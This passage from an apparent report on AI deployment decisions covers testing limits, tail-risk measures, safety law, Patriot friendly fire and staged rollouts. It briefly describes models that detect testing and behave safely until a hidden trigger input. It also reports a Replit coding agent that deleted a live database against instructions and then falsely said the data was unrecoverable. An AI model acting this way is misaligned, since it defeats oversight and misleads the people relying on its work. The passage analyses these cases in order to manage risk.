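A commander who relied on the mock battles would have worried too little about tanks but too much about artillery. At the training center, 3.6% of artillery missions hit friendly forces. Only about a third of missions hit anything, so friendly forces were hit in roughly one in ten of those. Yet the Office of Technology Assessment found no artillery friendly fire in the Gulf War, apart from the shell that burst early and killed a soldier.

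The causes of error can also depend on the test site. In California, crews fired on friendly forces more often because they were disoriented than because they misidentified a vehicle. Preliminary data from a smaller range in Germany, where hills provided easy landmarks, suggested that misidentification was the more common cause there. After the Gulf War, the Army began occasionally sending stray friendly vehicles into its exercises so that crews could practise holding fire in a situation that earlier training had mostly left out.

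AI test sets have a similar problem. Kaur compared two public collections of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The attack prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, by two measures. Most of those users were not attackers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the collections resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

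An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully. The Alignment Research Center describes an extreme case, in which a model behaves safely until it receives one particular input, which it expects to meet in use but the testers can't predict or create. Such a model could pass any number of trials. Evidence about its internal workings might reveal the problem, but only if the testers' estimate accounts for the information the model has about its future inputs.

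### Combining tests with evidence about the design

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London, argued that testing alone could not establish the reliability expected of the most critical aircraft software. A common target was at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software met this target would take three billion hours of testing without a catastrophic failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

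One reply, which Littlewood and others developed in later work, is to combine the test with evidence about how engineers built the system. Suppose that evidence gives a probability *h* that the system can't make the severe error at all. If it can, its error rate *x* is unknown. A high rate would probably have shown up in the test, and a low one does little harm. The product of the rate and the chance of a clean test, *x*(1 − *x*)ⁿ, is largest when *x* is about 1/*n*, where it equals about 1/(2.72*n*). So after *n* clean trials, the expected error rate is at most about:

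(1 − *h*) / (2.72 × *h* × *n*)

If *h* is 90%, about 41,000 clean trials bring the expected rate below one in a million. This is weaker than 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in a million, but it is often the relevant claim because the break-even calculation uses expected harm.

*h* is hard to justify. Nobody can currently give a convincing 90% probability that a large language model will never make a particular kind of error. Engineers may manage this for a small program that checks the model's output, such as one that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum, because they can read every line, prove that the program follows its specification, and test it separately. They would still need to check that the maximum is right for each drug and that no prescription can bypass the program. If doubts about either reduce *h* from 90% to 50%, the same 41,000 clean trials allow an expected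 error rate of up to nine in a million.

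## When the worst case should override the average

A system can pass the break-even test and still be a bad choice, because the test uses only average harm. Suppose two systems each bring benefits worth 50 a year. One does harm worth 10 every year. The other usually does no harm, but each year it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing harm worth 10,000. Both do harm worth 10 a year on average, so both have an average net benefit of 40. This figure leaves out the second system's tail risk, which is the risk of very rare, very large losses.

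### Measuring the worst years

Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1% of years. The first system loses 10 every year, so its worst years also average 10. Over 100,000 years, the second system would lose 10,000 in about 100 years and nothing in the rest. Its worst 1% would be those 100 years plus 900 with no loss, for an average of about 1,000, which is 100 times the first system's.

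Let *X* be a year's loss, *a* the share of years under study, and *t* the loss at the edge of that share. Then:

conditional value at risk = *t* + (average of max(*X* − *t*, 0)) / *a*

For the second system, *t* is zero, the average excess is 10 and *a* is 0.01, so the result is again 1,000. Banks long reported only *t*, called value at risk. By that measure, the second system scores zero and looks safer than the first. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced value at risk with conditional value at risk in its rules for trading losses.

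The result depends on the share someone chooses. The table adds a third system, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 100,000.

| Years averaged | Loses 10 every year | 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 | 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Worst 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Worst 0.1% | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Worst 0.01% | 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Results for the worst 1% of outcomes don't distinguish between the last two systems, although one can do ten times as much damage as the other. A report should therefore give results for several shares of the worst outcomes, as well as the largest loss that anyone considers possible.

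The first system kills about ten people every year, and the second has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000, so both average ten deaths a year. If each unit of harm is a death, there is a good argument for going by the average, because a decision-maker who would rather lose 20 people every year than run the 1-in-1,000 risk is accepting ten extra deaths a year. But 10,000 deaths at once may do more than 1,000 times the harm of ten, because hospitals run out of beds and a town may never recover. Engineers can also learn from the yearly deaths, whereas the second system has a 90% chance of running for a century without a warning. If these effects raise the harm of the disaster from 10,000 to the equivalent of 15,000 deaths, the second system's average rises to 15 a year and the first system is better on average, so some objections to averages are really objections to leaving out harms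 like these.

### Shared failure

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a system, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and each failure does 10 units of harm. If the faults are independent, the company should expect one failure a year, with a 37% chance of none, a 55% chance of one or two, and about a one-in-nine-million chance of ten or more. If the copies instead share a single fault that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing in a given year, most years pass without a failure, but when the fault appears, all 1,000 copies fail together and do 10,000 units of harm. The failure rate per copy and the average harm are the same in both cases.

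| Source of the risk | Average harm per year | Average in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10 | 44 |
| One-tenth shared | 10 | about 140 |
| All shared | 10 | 1,000 |

Even if only a small fraction of failures are shared across copies, they cause most of the bad years. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor. Testing one copy can't measure it, because even a million trials would show only how often that copy fails, not whether the other 999 would fail on the same day. A bad update could cause a shared failure, and so could an unusual news event that reaches every copy at once. Systems can also fail together without sharing software, as the loss of the three jets over Kuwait may show.

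Shared faults weaken backups for the same reason that a second human reviewer may add little. If one copy of a model checks another and each makes a given dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases, both will make it once in a million cases if their errors are independent. If a tenth of the risk is shared, both will make it about once in 10,000 cases.

### Putting the catastrophe in the sum

One response to a tail risk is to estimate it and weigh it with the other costs and benefits. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that US agencies should do this even when nobody can measure the probability. An official who approves a technology, bans it or does nothing is relying on some estimate of the odds, and writing it down lets other people criticise it.

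The essay mainly criticizes maxmin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Suppose a heart drug would save thousands of lives over ten years, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a danger that would harm millions. Maxmin rules out the drug. With invented figures of 5,000 lives saved and a million deaths in the worst case, the drug's expected death toll is ten, so rejecting it would lead to about 4,990 more deaths on average.

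Maxmin is also little help when every option could end in disaster. For example, research on new pathogens might start a pandemic, but forgoing it might mean failing to stop one. Phillips-Robins adds that people who apply precaution only above some minimum probability have to estimate the probability anyway, and could use that estimate in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Phillips-Robins doesn't want to rely on expected value alone, partly because of a problem philosophers call fanaticism. If someone claims that a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a loss of $1,000 trillion, its expected value is $1 million. Anyone who wants a larger budget can claim to prevent a larger loss. Phillips-Robins recommends giving wild estimates little weight compared with what similar projects have achieved, and requiring an argument that makes sense without multiplying the probability by the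 loss. That is good advice for flood defences, which have a long record, but a new kind of AI system may have no similar projects to compare it with.

### Can the average be infinite?

A stronger objection is that some risks have no finite average. Suppose a fire insurer's smallest claim is $1 million and its claims follow a power law, in which the probability density of a claim of size *x* is proportional to 1/*x*ᵏ. When *k* is between 1 and 2, every claim is finite but the average claim is infinite, so no premium can cover the expected loss. Even if the insurer prevented every kind of fire it has seen so far, its expected loss would still be infinite, because the largest fires haven't happened yet.

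The usual reply is that real losses have a maximum. The insurer can't pay out more than the total value of its policies. Phillips-Robins gives the same reply to the economist Martin Weitzman, whose "dismal theorem" implies that the expected cost of climate change is infinite under certain assumptions. The loss can't be greater than human extinction, and people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things, so they don't treat death as infinitely bad.

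That reply removes the infinity, but the answer can then depend on how high the maximum is. The table shows the insurer's average claim, in millions of dollars, when every claim above the maximum is counted as equal to the maximum.

| Largest possible claim | Average if *k* = 2 | Average if *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 8 | 62 |
| $10 billion | 10 | 199 |
| $100 billion | 13 | 631 |
| $1 trillion | 15 | 1,999 |

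The maximum hardly affects the average when *k* is 2, but when *k* is 1.5, each tenfold increase in the maximum roughly triples the average. With *k* at 1.5 and a maximum of $10 billion, about 97% of claims are below $1 billion, yet preventing all of them would still reduce the expected loss by only 15%. Similarly, a developer who fixes each fault as it appears could prevent most failures but barely reduce the expected loss. This would be true only if AI failures are as unevenly distributed as these claims, which nobody has established.

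A contractual maximum also limits only what the insurer pays. If a fire does $50 billion of damage and the policies cover $10 billion, the owners of the buildings bear the rest. Physical limits are more reassuring because they limit the harm itself. For example, a single delivery drone can fall on only a limited number of people.

Ordinary cases often can't show how likely extreme outcomes are. Phillips-Robins cites an official estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has a 90% chance of warming the planet by two to five degrees, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than five degrees. Both a bell curve and a curve with a fat tail are consistent with the same central estimate. Under the bell curve, warming above about six degrees is very unlikely. With a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1%.

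### The case for precaution

Precaution means acting against an extreme threat even when nobody can give its probability. Critics of precaution can easily attack the heart drug example, but there are two better arguments for precaution.

A tiny probability is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Suppose engineers calculate a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of disaster, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that their model is wrong and the real risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, of which about 10 come from the possible mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in 2010 about the claim that particle accelerators could not destroy the Earth.

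A second reason to override the average is that waiting keeps a choice open. Suppose a system would bring benefits of 100 but has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would cause an irreversible harm of 5,000. Deploying it now has an expected value of 100 − 50 = 50. If waiting a year would lose 20 of benefits but reveal whether the fault exists, there is a 99% chance that the developer would deploy and gain 80, for an expected value of about 79. Waiting is therefore the better choice, even though deploying now has a positive expected value. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions of this kind in 1974.

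A careful cost-benefit analysis can include both arguments, and the second can also favour deployment. If the developer learned nothing during the year of waiting, the expected value of waiting would be 80 − 50 = 30, so it would be better to deploy now. Deploying now would also be better if operators could stop the harm early and limit it to 500, since it would then be worth about 95. Precaution is most useful when a delay loses little benefit, the developer can get the missing information, and nobody could undo the harm.

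### A budget that benefits can't buy back

RADE, the deployment framework from the section on weighing benefits and harms, keeps severe harms out of the sum and instead sets a limit, or budget, on their probability. By default, Abbas and colleagues give a harm its own budget if it falls on people who did not accept the risk, or if an analyst could only guess at its value. The operator shouldn't set the budgets alone, because looser budgets make more of its systems look acceptable. At a minimum, the operator should publish the budgets and the reasons for them.

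The budget also has to hold for each affected group. Suppose the budget is one severe error per million requests, 99% of users face a rate of 0.5 per million, and the other 1%, who write in a language the model handles badly, face 50 per million. The overall rate is just under one per million, so the system meets the budget on average even though the smaller group's rate is 50 times the budget. Checking each group is fairer but takes much more testing, because by the rule of three each group needs about three million trials of its own without a severe error.

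This approach protects people whom a company might otherwise harm for a large enough profit. But a limit per request, like the cap on the false-alarm rate, doesn't limit total harm. It also doesn't limit how many errors happen at once, because 1,000 copies of a system can meet it whether their faults are shared or independent. A budget for severe harm therefore needs at least two more numbers, the expected total per year and the size of the largest single incident.

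### At least as good as today, or as safe as practicable

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the comparable system already in use. In the earlier notation, where *p* is the system's rate of severe errors and *q* is the rate without it, *p* must be no higher than *q*, however valuable the new system is. The rule doesn't require anyone to put a price on a life, and it leaves passengers no worse off on average.

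If present practice is dangerous, GAMAB permits an equally dangerous replacement, and if there is no comparable system, it cannot be applied. Because it compares overall risk, it would also allow an operator to replace the system that loses 10 every year with the one that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000.

British safety law instead requires the operator to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mine, the court held that an employer could omit a safety measure only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a safeguard would halve the 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000. It would prevent an average loss of 5 a year, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to 5 a year on it. If a regulator considered a cost grossly disproportionate only when it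 exceeded three times the benefit, the operator would have to spend up to 15 a year.

ALARP gives operators a reason to keep improving a system that is already legal, but an operator could satisfy it with a very dangerous system that nobody knows how to make safer. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, therefore adds upper limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it set the highest tolerable risk of death for a member of the public at about 1 in 10,000 a year. It also proposed a separate limit for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once every 5,000 years.

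Only one of the two systems described at the start of this section meets the second limit. If each unit of harm is a death and each system exposes a million people, the average risk to each person is one in 100,000 a year, well within the first limit. But the system that could kill 10,000 people has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing so each year, which is five times the limit for disasters. The system that kills ten people a year stays far below that limit.

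### How the new AI laws define a catastrophe

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, also draws a line at 50 people. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to either of two results:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
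- more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property

The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them; or evades the control of its developer or user.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, uses the same definition and adds that a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. The governor signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states started with a higher threshold. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly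 analysis, and the National Law Review describes a version of the RAISE Act that started at 100.

Both laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law makes the 50-person threshold a test that a model must pass before release, and neither sets a probability. A Californian developer therefore has to decide what "foreseeable and material" means, whereas a British regulator can compare an estimated frequency with one in 5,000 years.

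Many of the severe errors discussed so far would fall outside these definitions. Knight Capital's $440 million loss was too small. An AI dosing assistant that gave fatal advice to one patient in each of 100 hospitals would kill more than 50 people, but lawyers could argue about whether that was a single incident. An honest mistake in advice that a doctor approved is also probably none of the three kinds of conduct. A hospital that relied on the legal definition would overlook this kind of shared failure, which it should worry about.

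*Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic suggested a federal bill that would let the government block the release of a model posing an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft by Senate negotiators that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. The lack of a stated probability matters more if the government can block releases, because someone has to decide how likely the disaster must be before the government may act.

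### Work on common thresholds

AI companies have their own risk thresholds, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found no single set that everyone accepts. Most of these thresholds describe what a model can do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that a capability is only a source of risk, and that the harm also depends on who attacks, what they attack and how. They contrast capability thresholds with American aviation rules, which require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Their method is meant to produce statements of the form "there is an *X*% chance that damage will exceed $*Y* in a year". A series of these statements for different values of *Y* is enough to calculate conditional value at risk.

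In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum standard for all companies, based on the expected harm that a model adds. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success costs $2 million, for a total of $200 million. If a model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the total rises to $600 million, so the model adds $400 million. They then multiply the added harm by a factor that reflects how the company releases the model. If only vetted customers had access and the factor was 0.2, the model would add $80 million.

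The paper's values for cyberattacks are illustrative guesses, and it gives none for biological weapons because there is too little evidence. It also measures harm differently from the laws, adding it up over a year, whereas SB 53 applies to a single incident. One estimate in the paper puts the world's cybercrime losses at about $500 billion a year. A model that increased them by 1% would do $5 billion of damage a year, perhaps without any single attack reaching $1 billion. A regulator needs a limit on yearly harm as well as one on harm from a single incident, because each misses harms that the other would catch.

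### Weapons and the duty to distinguish civilians

SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so they do little to restrain American military AI. The law of armed conflict applies instead. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires warring parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to attack only military targets. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts this basic duty as binding.

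Adding up the expected harms can favor shooting when the protocol forbids it. If a commander believes that missing an attacker is nine times as bad as shooting a civilian, the threshold formula favors firing at anyone with more than a 10% chance of being an attacker. Close to that threshold, about nine in ten people shot would be civilians. Under the protocol, soldiers who doubt whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one, however many of their own side they expect to save by firing. The protocol doesn't give a percentage for how much doubt triggers this duty, so a designer still needs legal advice on where to put the threshold.

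An attack on a military target can be lawful even if civilians die. The attacker must take feasible precautions, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Commanders have to make this comparison for each attack, so an excessive attack today is unlawful even if the targeting system spared 1,000 civilians last month.

An honest mistake isn't automatically a violation. Whether it is one depends partly on what the attackers knew and what they did to check. But if a commander knows that a system can't tell fighters from residents in a crowded city, its good record at sea doesn't justify using it there. The protocol also prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target.

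This duty protects civilians, not the attackers' own troops. The Vietnam officers who accepted ten casualties from their own artillery to prevent twenty from enemy fire were deciding for soldiers under their command. If the ten had been villagers, the officers could not have justified the shelling just by showing that it reduced total casualties.

### Conditions that favour a hard limit

A hard limit blocks a deployment whatever its benefits. A large possible harm doesn't by itself justify a hard limit, because it can be weighed against the benefits. Four conditions make that weighing a poor guide to whether to deploy.

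One reason to let the worst case override the average is that nobody could undo the harm. The useful test is whether people could notice the first failures and stop the rest, because every death is irreversible and societies still allow cars. A hospital has some chance to react if a dosing assistant harms one patient at a time, but it may be too late to react once a model has helped someone release a contagious pathogen.

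The second case is a fault shared by many copies of a system, and here the limit should apply to the largest single incident. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions a typical safety goal from engineering: "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Few AI systems could meet that goal, but a developer can adopt a weaker version, such as requiring that no single failure could injure more than 50 people. Waymo's cars pass the ordinary tally, so the remaining reason to set a hard limit for them is mostly that one fault could affect the whole fleet at once.

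Not knowing how likely extreme losses are is a reason to set a limit when reasonable assumptions about them give opposite answers. If the fire insurer's largest possible claim is $10 billion, its average claim is $10 million or $199 million, depending on *k*. With a premium of $50 million per claim, the insurer would be very profitable in the first case and bankrupt in the second. More precise arithmetic won't help until someone finds out which value of *k* is right.

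The last condition is that the victims never agreed to the risk and don't share the benefits. A patient can accept a dangerous operation for the sake of a cure, but bystanders under a drone's flight path have no such choice. The earlier rule that no group's risk may rise is a sensible hard limit for them.

A hard limit can backfire when doing without the system is also dangerous. Suppose a city has a 2-in-1,000 chance each year of a missile attack that would kill 10,000 people. A defence system would prevent all such attacks, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an equally deadly accident. A rule against any system with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people would block it and leave the city with twice the risk. In such cases, the limit should apply to the total risk people face, including the risk from refusing to deploy.

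## Restricting, staging and withdrawing a deployment

Decision-makers can usually deploy a system partially, by limiting where it runs, what it may do and how fast its use grows. Each restriction reduces the system's operational value, so it is worth imposing only if the harm it prevents outweighs that loss.

### The remedies for Patriot

The Defense Science Board did not recommend withdrawing Patriot after the two shoot-downs of 2003. It wanted the military to repair the Mode 4 IFF equipment, give friendly aircraft safe corridors for the flight home, share more information between air-defence systems, and give operators more control.

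The IFF fault was already known. Mode 4 had performed just as poorly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Information sharing was also much worse than people assumed. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis warships were supposed to share what they detected, but they lacked the communication links and the means of matching one radar's contacts with another's. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak. Giving operators more control would also have required new software, displays and training.

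Corridors protect the likely victims even if the battery's identification doesn't improve. Pilots follow an agreed route home, and batteries hold fire along it, but an enemy may use the same route. Ballistic missiles can't follow a corridor, so a corridor would have interfered little with Patriot's main job of intercepting them, but a battery that held fire there would have been more exposed to anti-radiation missiles.

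If, hypothetically, repaired IFF prevented 80% of mistaken shots and corridors prevented 80% of the rest, 4% would remain. That 25-fold reduction is slightly more than the 22-fold reduction Patriot would have needed to bring its share of wrong shots down to 1%. But battle damage can both knock out a transponder and force a pilot to take the shortest way home, which may be outside the corridors. If a tenth of the mistaken shots involve flights that neither remedy protects, the reduction can be at most tenfold.

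The Army planned to replace Patriot gradually with a new system called MEADS. The Board also advised keeping Patriot in good condition while engineers proved each new component. In 2011 the United States announced that it would not buy MEADS, so it still needed Patriot.

### Changing the mode with the conditions

The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require largely automatic operation. Estimating how heavy an attack has to be requires some assumptions. Suppose, as before, that closer control would prevent every mistaken shot but let one missile in nine through, and that each interception saves one life. Automatic operation then saves an extra 0.11 lives per missile. In 2003, it killed three aircrew in 41,000 friendly flights, or about 0.00007 people per flight. At that rate, automatic operation is better when there are fewer than about 1,500 friendly flights per missile.

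The coalition flew about 1,400 flights a day, so the switching point was roughly one missile a day. Iraq's nine missiles in 30 days was well below that rate, while a raid of 50 missiles in an hour would strongly favour automatic operation. If each interception saved ten lives, for instance because the missiles carried chemical warheads, one missile every 11 days would justify the automatic mode.

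Somebody still has to change the battery's mode in time. The first missiles of a surprise attack will arrive while it is in the slower mode. Crews also need practice in both modes. The opposite risk is that a battery stays automatic long after the attack has ended. A commander can reduce this risk by making automatic operation expire after a few hours unless someone renews it.

The same reasoning supports restricting a system to certain places. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground, where enemies hide among civilians. Ramos led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised fire on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers, after radio intercepts, the snipers and the machine-gun team had all indicated an enemy.

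That example is a human error, and Ramos accepts that an AI system that flagged contradictions might have helped. The argument against letting AI make the decision rests on what Ramos thinks such systems can't understand, not on measured error rates. A clear sky makes targets easier to tell apart, but it doesn't change the base rate, which was very low over Iraq. Whoever chooses where a system may operate should check both.

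### Limiting what the system may do

A system can prepare an action without authority to carry it out. In a customer-support example from Abbas and colleagues, an assistant may draft the explanation of a refund but may not issue the refund until a separate check has approved it. They recommend a very low failure budget for such irreversible actions. Most of the assistant's value comes from the drafting, so the restriction removes little of that value.

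A limit is much stronger if the system is technically unable to exceed it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because policy forbids using their fully autonomous mode. A commander under pressure could change such a policy much faster than an engineer could add a missing capability.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. The instruction was only text in a conversation and did not remove the agent's access to the data.

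The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan changes without making them. Separating the databases protects live data and the planning mode limits the agent's authority, and neither requires a more reliable model.

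### A full decision for a software agent

The Replit case doesn't provide an error rate, so this example uses an invented company that wants an agent to maintain its customers' databases. The agent would do 4,000 tasks a week, or 200,000 in a 50-week year, and save $20 of staff time on each. Destroying a customer's data would cost $2 million, a mistake the company's staff almost never make.

The break-even rate is $20 / $2 million, or 1 in 100,000. At that rate the agent would destroy two databases a year, and the $4 million loss would cancel the $4 million saving. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300,000 trials with no destroyed database to show that the true rate is lower. The agent would take a year and a half to do that many tasks in normal use, although the company could run the trials faster on copies of the databases.

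Now suppose the company keeps backups from which staff can restore a database in a few hours, so a deletion costs $20,000. The break-even rate rises to 1 in 1,000, and the number of clean trials needed falls to about 3,000, less than a week's work. The agent makes as many mistakes as before, but each is a hundredth as harmful, so the company needs only a hundredth as much testing.

This works only if the backups can be restored. If a restore fails, the company loses the full $2 million.

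| Chance that a restore fails | Average harm per deletion | Break-even rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | $39,800 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 10% | $218,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 33,000 |
| 100% (no backup) | $2 million | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

The company can test the backups separately. Thirty successful practice restores in a row put the failure rate below about 10%, and 300 put it below about 1%. But practice restores don't test whether the agent could delete a database and its backup in a single mistake, so the backups should be kept under a separate account that the agent can't reach.

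The company could also stop the agent from deleting anything. Suppose 5% of tasks involve a deletion, and each deletion takes $40 of staff time to do by hand. The restriction costs an average of $2 per task. If it prevents every severe error, it is worthwhile without backups when the agent's error rate is above one in a million. With reliable backups already in place, the restriction prevents less loss, so it is worthwhile only when the rate is above 1 in 10,000.

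After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so the company can't yet tell whether it needs the second safeguard. At that rate it would have to restore 200 databases a year. It would break even only if customers tolerated occasional restores, which is the assumption behind the $20,000 figure, and many would leave after the second or third. On these figures the company should go ahead with tested backups, withhold permission to delete at first, and start with a small number of tasks. It can consider allowing the agent to delete after about 30,000 clean trials that include attempted deletions, which would put the rate below 1 in 10,000.

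### Staged exposure

The size of each step can follow from the record so far. After *n* clean uses, the error rate is probably below 3/*n*. If the next stage has *m* uses, the expected number of severe errors in it is at most:

3*m* / *n*

At any point in the rollout, a stage one-third as large as the record so far therefore has at most one expected severe error. If the company starts with 3,000 clean trials, the first stage would be 1,000 tasks, with an expected loss of at most $20,000. If each stage adds a third to the record, the company would reach 300,000 clean uses after about 16 stages. Doubling the record each time would take only seven stages, but each could have up to three expected severe errors.

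These limits apply only if the next stage resembles the earlier ones. Companies tend to begin with their simplest customers, whose data is easy to restore, so a clean record with them is weak evidence of how the system would perform on a hospital's database. Each new kind of customer or task should start with its own small stage.

A stage also has to last long enough for people to find errors. If customers check certain records only at the end of the month, a week without reported errors may mean only that nobody has looked yet. The company should wait for those checks before it expands the deployment.

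Updates also need to be released in stages, because a faulty update can reach every copy at once. At Knight Capital in 2012, a configuration error in new trading software reactivated code the firm no longer used, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah list canary deployment, which means releasing an update to a small share of the system first, among the measures that could have made such a failure less likely. It also limits the damage. If the fault had affected only 1% of the orders, and losses were proportional to orders, the firm would have lost about $4.4 million in the same time.

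### What one failure can show

If the company had gone ahead without backups and the agent had destroyed one customer's data in its first 50,000 tasks, the observed rate would be 1 in 50,000, twice the break-even rate. But the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 5 in 10 million to 1.1 in 10,000, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one-twentieth of the break-even rate to 11 times it. An agent exactly at break-even would have a 39% chance of making at least one such error in 50,000 tasks.

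The timing of the first error adds some evidence about how often an agent fails. A company may be unsure whether its agent fails once in 10,000 tasks or once in a million. A first failure at task 1,000 multiplies the odds of the higher failure rate by about 90. If the first failure comes at task 50,000 instead, those odds fall slightly, because an agent with the higher rate would probably have failed long before.

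To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000 despite the one error, the company would need a total of about 474,000 tasks, which means more than two further years without another error. Since better statistics won't arrive soon, the case for carrying on has to be that it is likely to do less harm than stopping.

The company saves $80,000 each week the agent works. The table compares that saving with the expected weekly loss at three failure rates consistent with the one failure.

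| True rate | Expected weekly loss without backups | Expected weekly loss with reliable backups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10 million | $4,000 | $40 |
| 1 in 50,000 | $160,000 | $1,600 |
| 1.1 in 10,000 | about $900,000 | about $9,000 |

If the company has no backups, it should suspend the agent. A pause costs $80,000 a week, but continuing could cost more than ten times that, and an investigation may find the cause within days. If the company has reliable backups, it can keep the agent running while it investigates, because even at the highest of these rates, errors would cost much less than the agent saves.

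Suspending at the first failure is also right when the same fault could affect many copies within hours, or when nobody could undo a second error. It makes less sense when stopping is dangerous. The second Patriot shoot-down came on 2 April 2003, ten days after the first, which destroyed a Tornado. But if the coalition had switched off every battery after the first, its troops would have had no Patriot defence against the remaining missiles. In such a case, it is better to respond to a first failure by moving to a more restricted mode, such as closer operator control, and keeping aircraft away from the batteries where possible.

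### Fixing the withdrawal rule in advance

A rule for restricting or withdrawing a system is harder to argue away if it was written before deployment. After a severe error, the people who built or bought the system have strong reasons to call the error a freak event. In Hawley's account of Patriot after the war, the request to release new software mostly left out known problems, which suggests how easily this can happen.

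The rule must specify a number of errors and a number of uses. The table gives the chance that each of two simple rules would suspend the agent within 50,000 tasks.

| True rate | Suspend at the first severe error | Suspend at the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 22% | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 (break-even) | 39% | 9% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 92% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 96% |

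The first rule sometimes stops a good agent, while the second never stops a bad one until it has made two severe errors. If each error costs $2 million, an unnecessary pause of a few weeks costs less than a second error. The company could reasonably wait for a second or even a third error if each cost $20,000.

The company often doesn't have to wait for severe errors to occur. If the agent has no permission to delete, the software can log each blocked attempt at a wrongful deletion. Five such attempts in 10,000 tasks would put the rate of attempts between about 1.6 and 12 in 10,000. The upper bound is about seven times the lower, compared with about 220 times after a single error, and no customer has lost anything. The company could use this count to decide whether the agent should ever have permission to delete.

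The rule should also name the person who can stop the system and someone who can act when that person is unavailable. If they don't reach a decision within a set time, such as an hour, the system should be suspended by default, unless stopping it is more dangerous than letting it run. The company should also practise stopping the system. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished, so engineers have to decide where it can safely stop. Staff must also be able to take over the work, which becomes harder the longer they have gone without doing it.

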